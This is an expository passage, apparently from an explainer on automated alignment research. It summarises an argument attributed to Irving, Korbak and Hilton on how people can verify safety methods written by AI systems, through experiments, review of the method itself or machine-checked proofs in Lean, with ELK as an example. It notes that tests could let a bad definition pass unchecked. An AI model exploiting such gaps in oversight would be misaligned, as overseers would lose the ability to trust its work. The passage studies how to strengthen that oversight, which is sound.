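- AI systems write the method, and people check it by running experiments on the models it produces.
- AI systems write the method, and people check the method itself, including the reasoning behind it.

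Irving and his co-authors argue that relying on experiments saves people less work than it appears to, because someone still has to explain why a method that passes the experiments would be safe. One option is to study the method and understand why it works, which is the third approach. The other is to have a good reason to trust the whole arrangement of AI researcher, tools and experiments. But people designed that arrangement, so it is in effect a human-written safety method and needs as much scrutiny as any other. Irving and his co-authors don't object to such an arrangement, which might be much faster than working by hand, but they want a safety case for it in advance.

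Requiring a machine-checked proof is a version of the third approach in which the kernel does much of the checking. People still have to judge the definitions. The same argument applies if they try to avoid this by accepting any definition that passes a fixed set of tests. They would need a reason to think that no bad definition could pass. If they had such a reason, the tests would amount to a specification that people had written, and the AI system would only have filled in the details.

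Irving, Korbak and Hilton therefore recommend deciding in advance what standard of evidence AI-written arguments must meet and who will check them. For ELK, the checkers would need practice at inventing bad reporters as well as reading Lean. There may be few such people, since Carlsmith notes that alignment is a young field with few experts who could give feedback.
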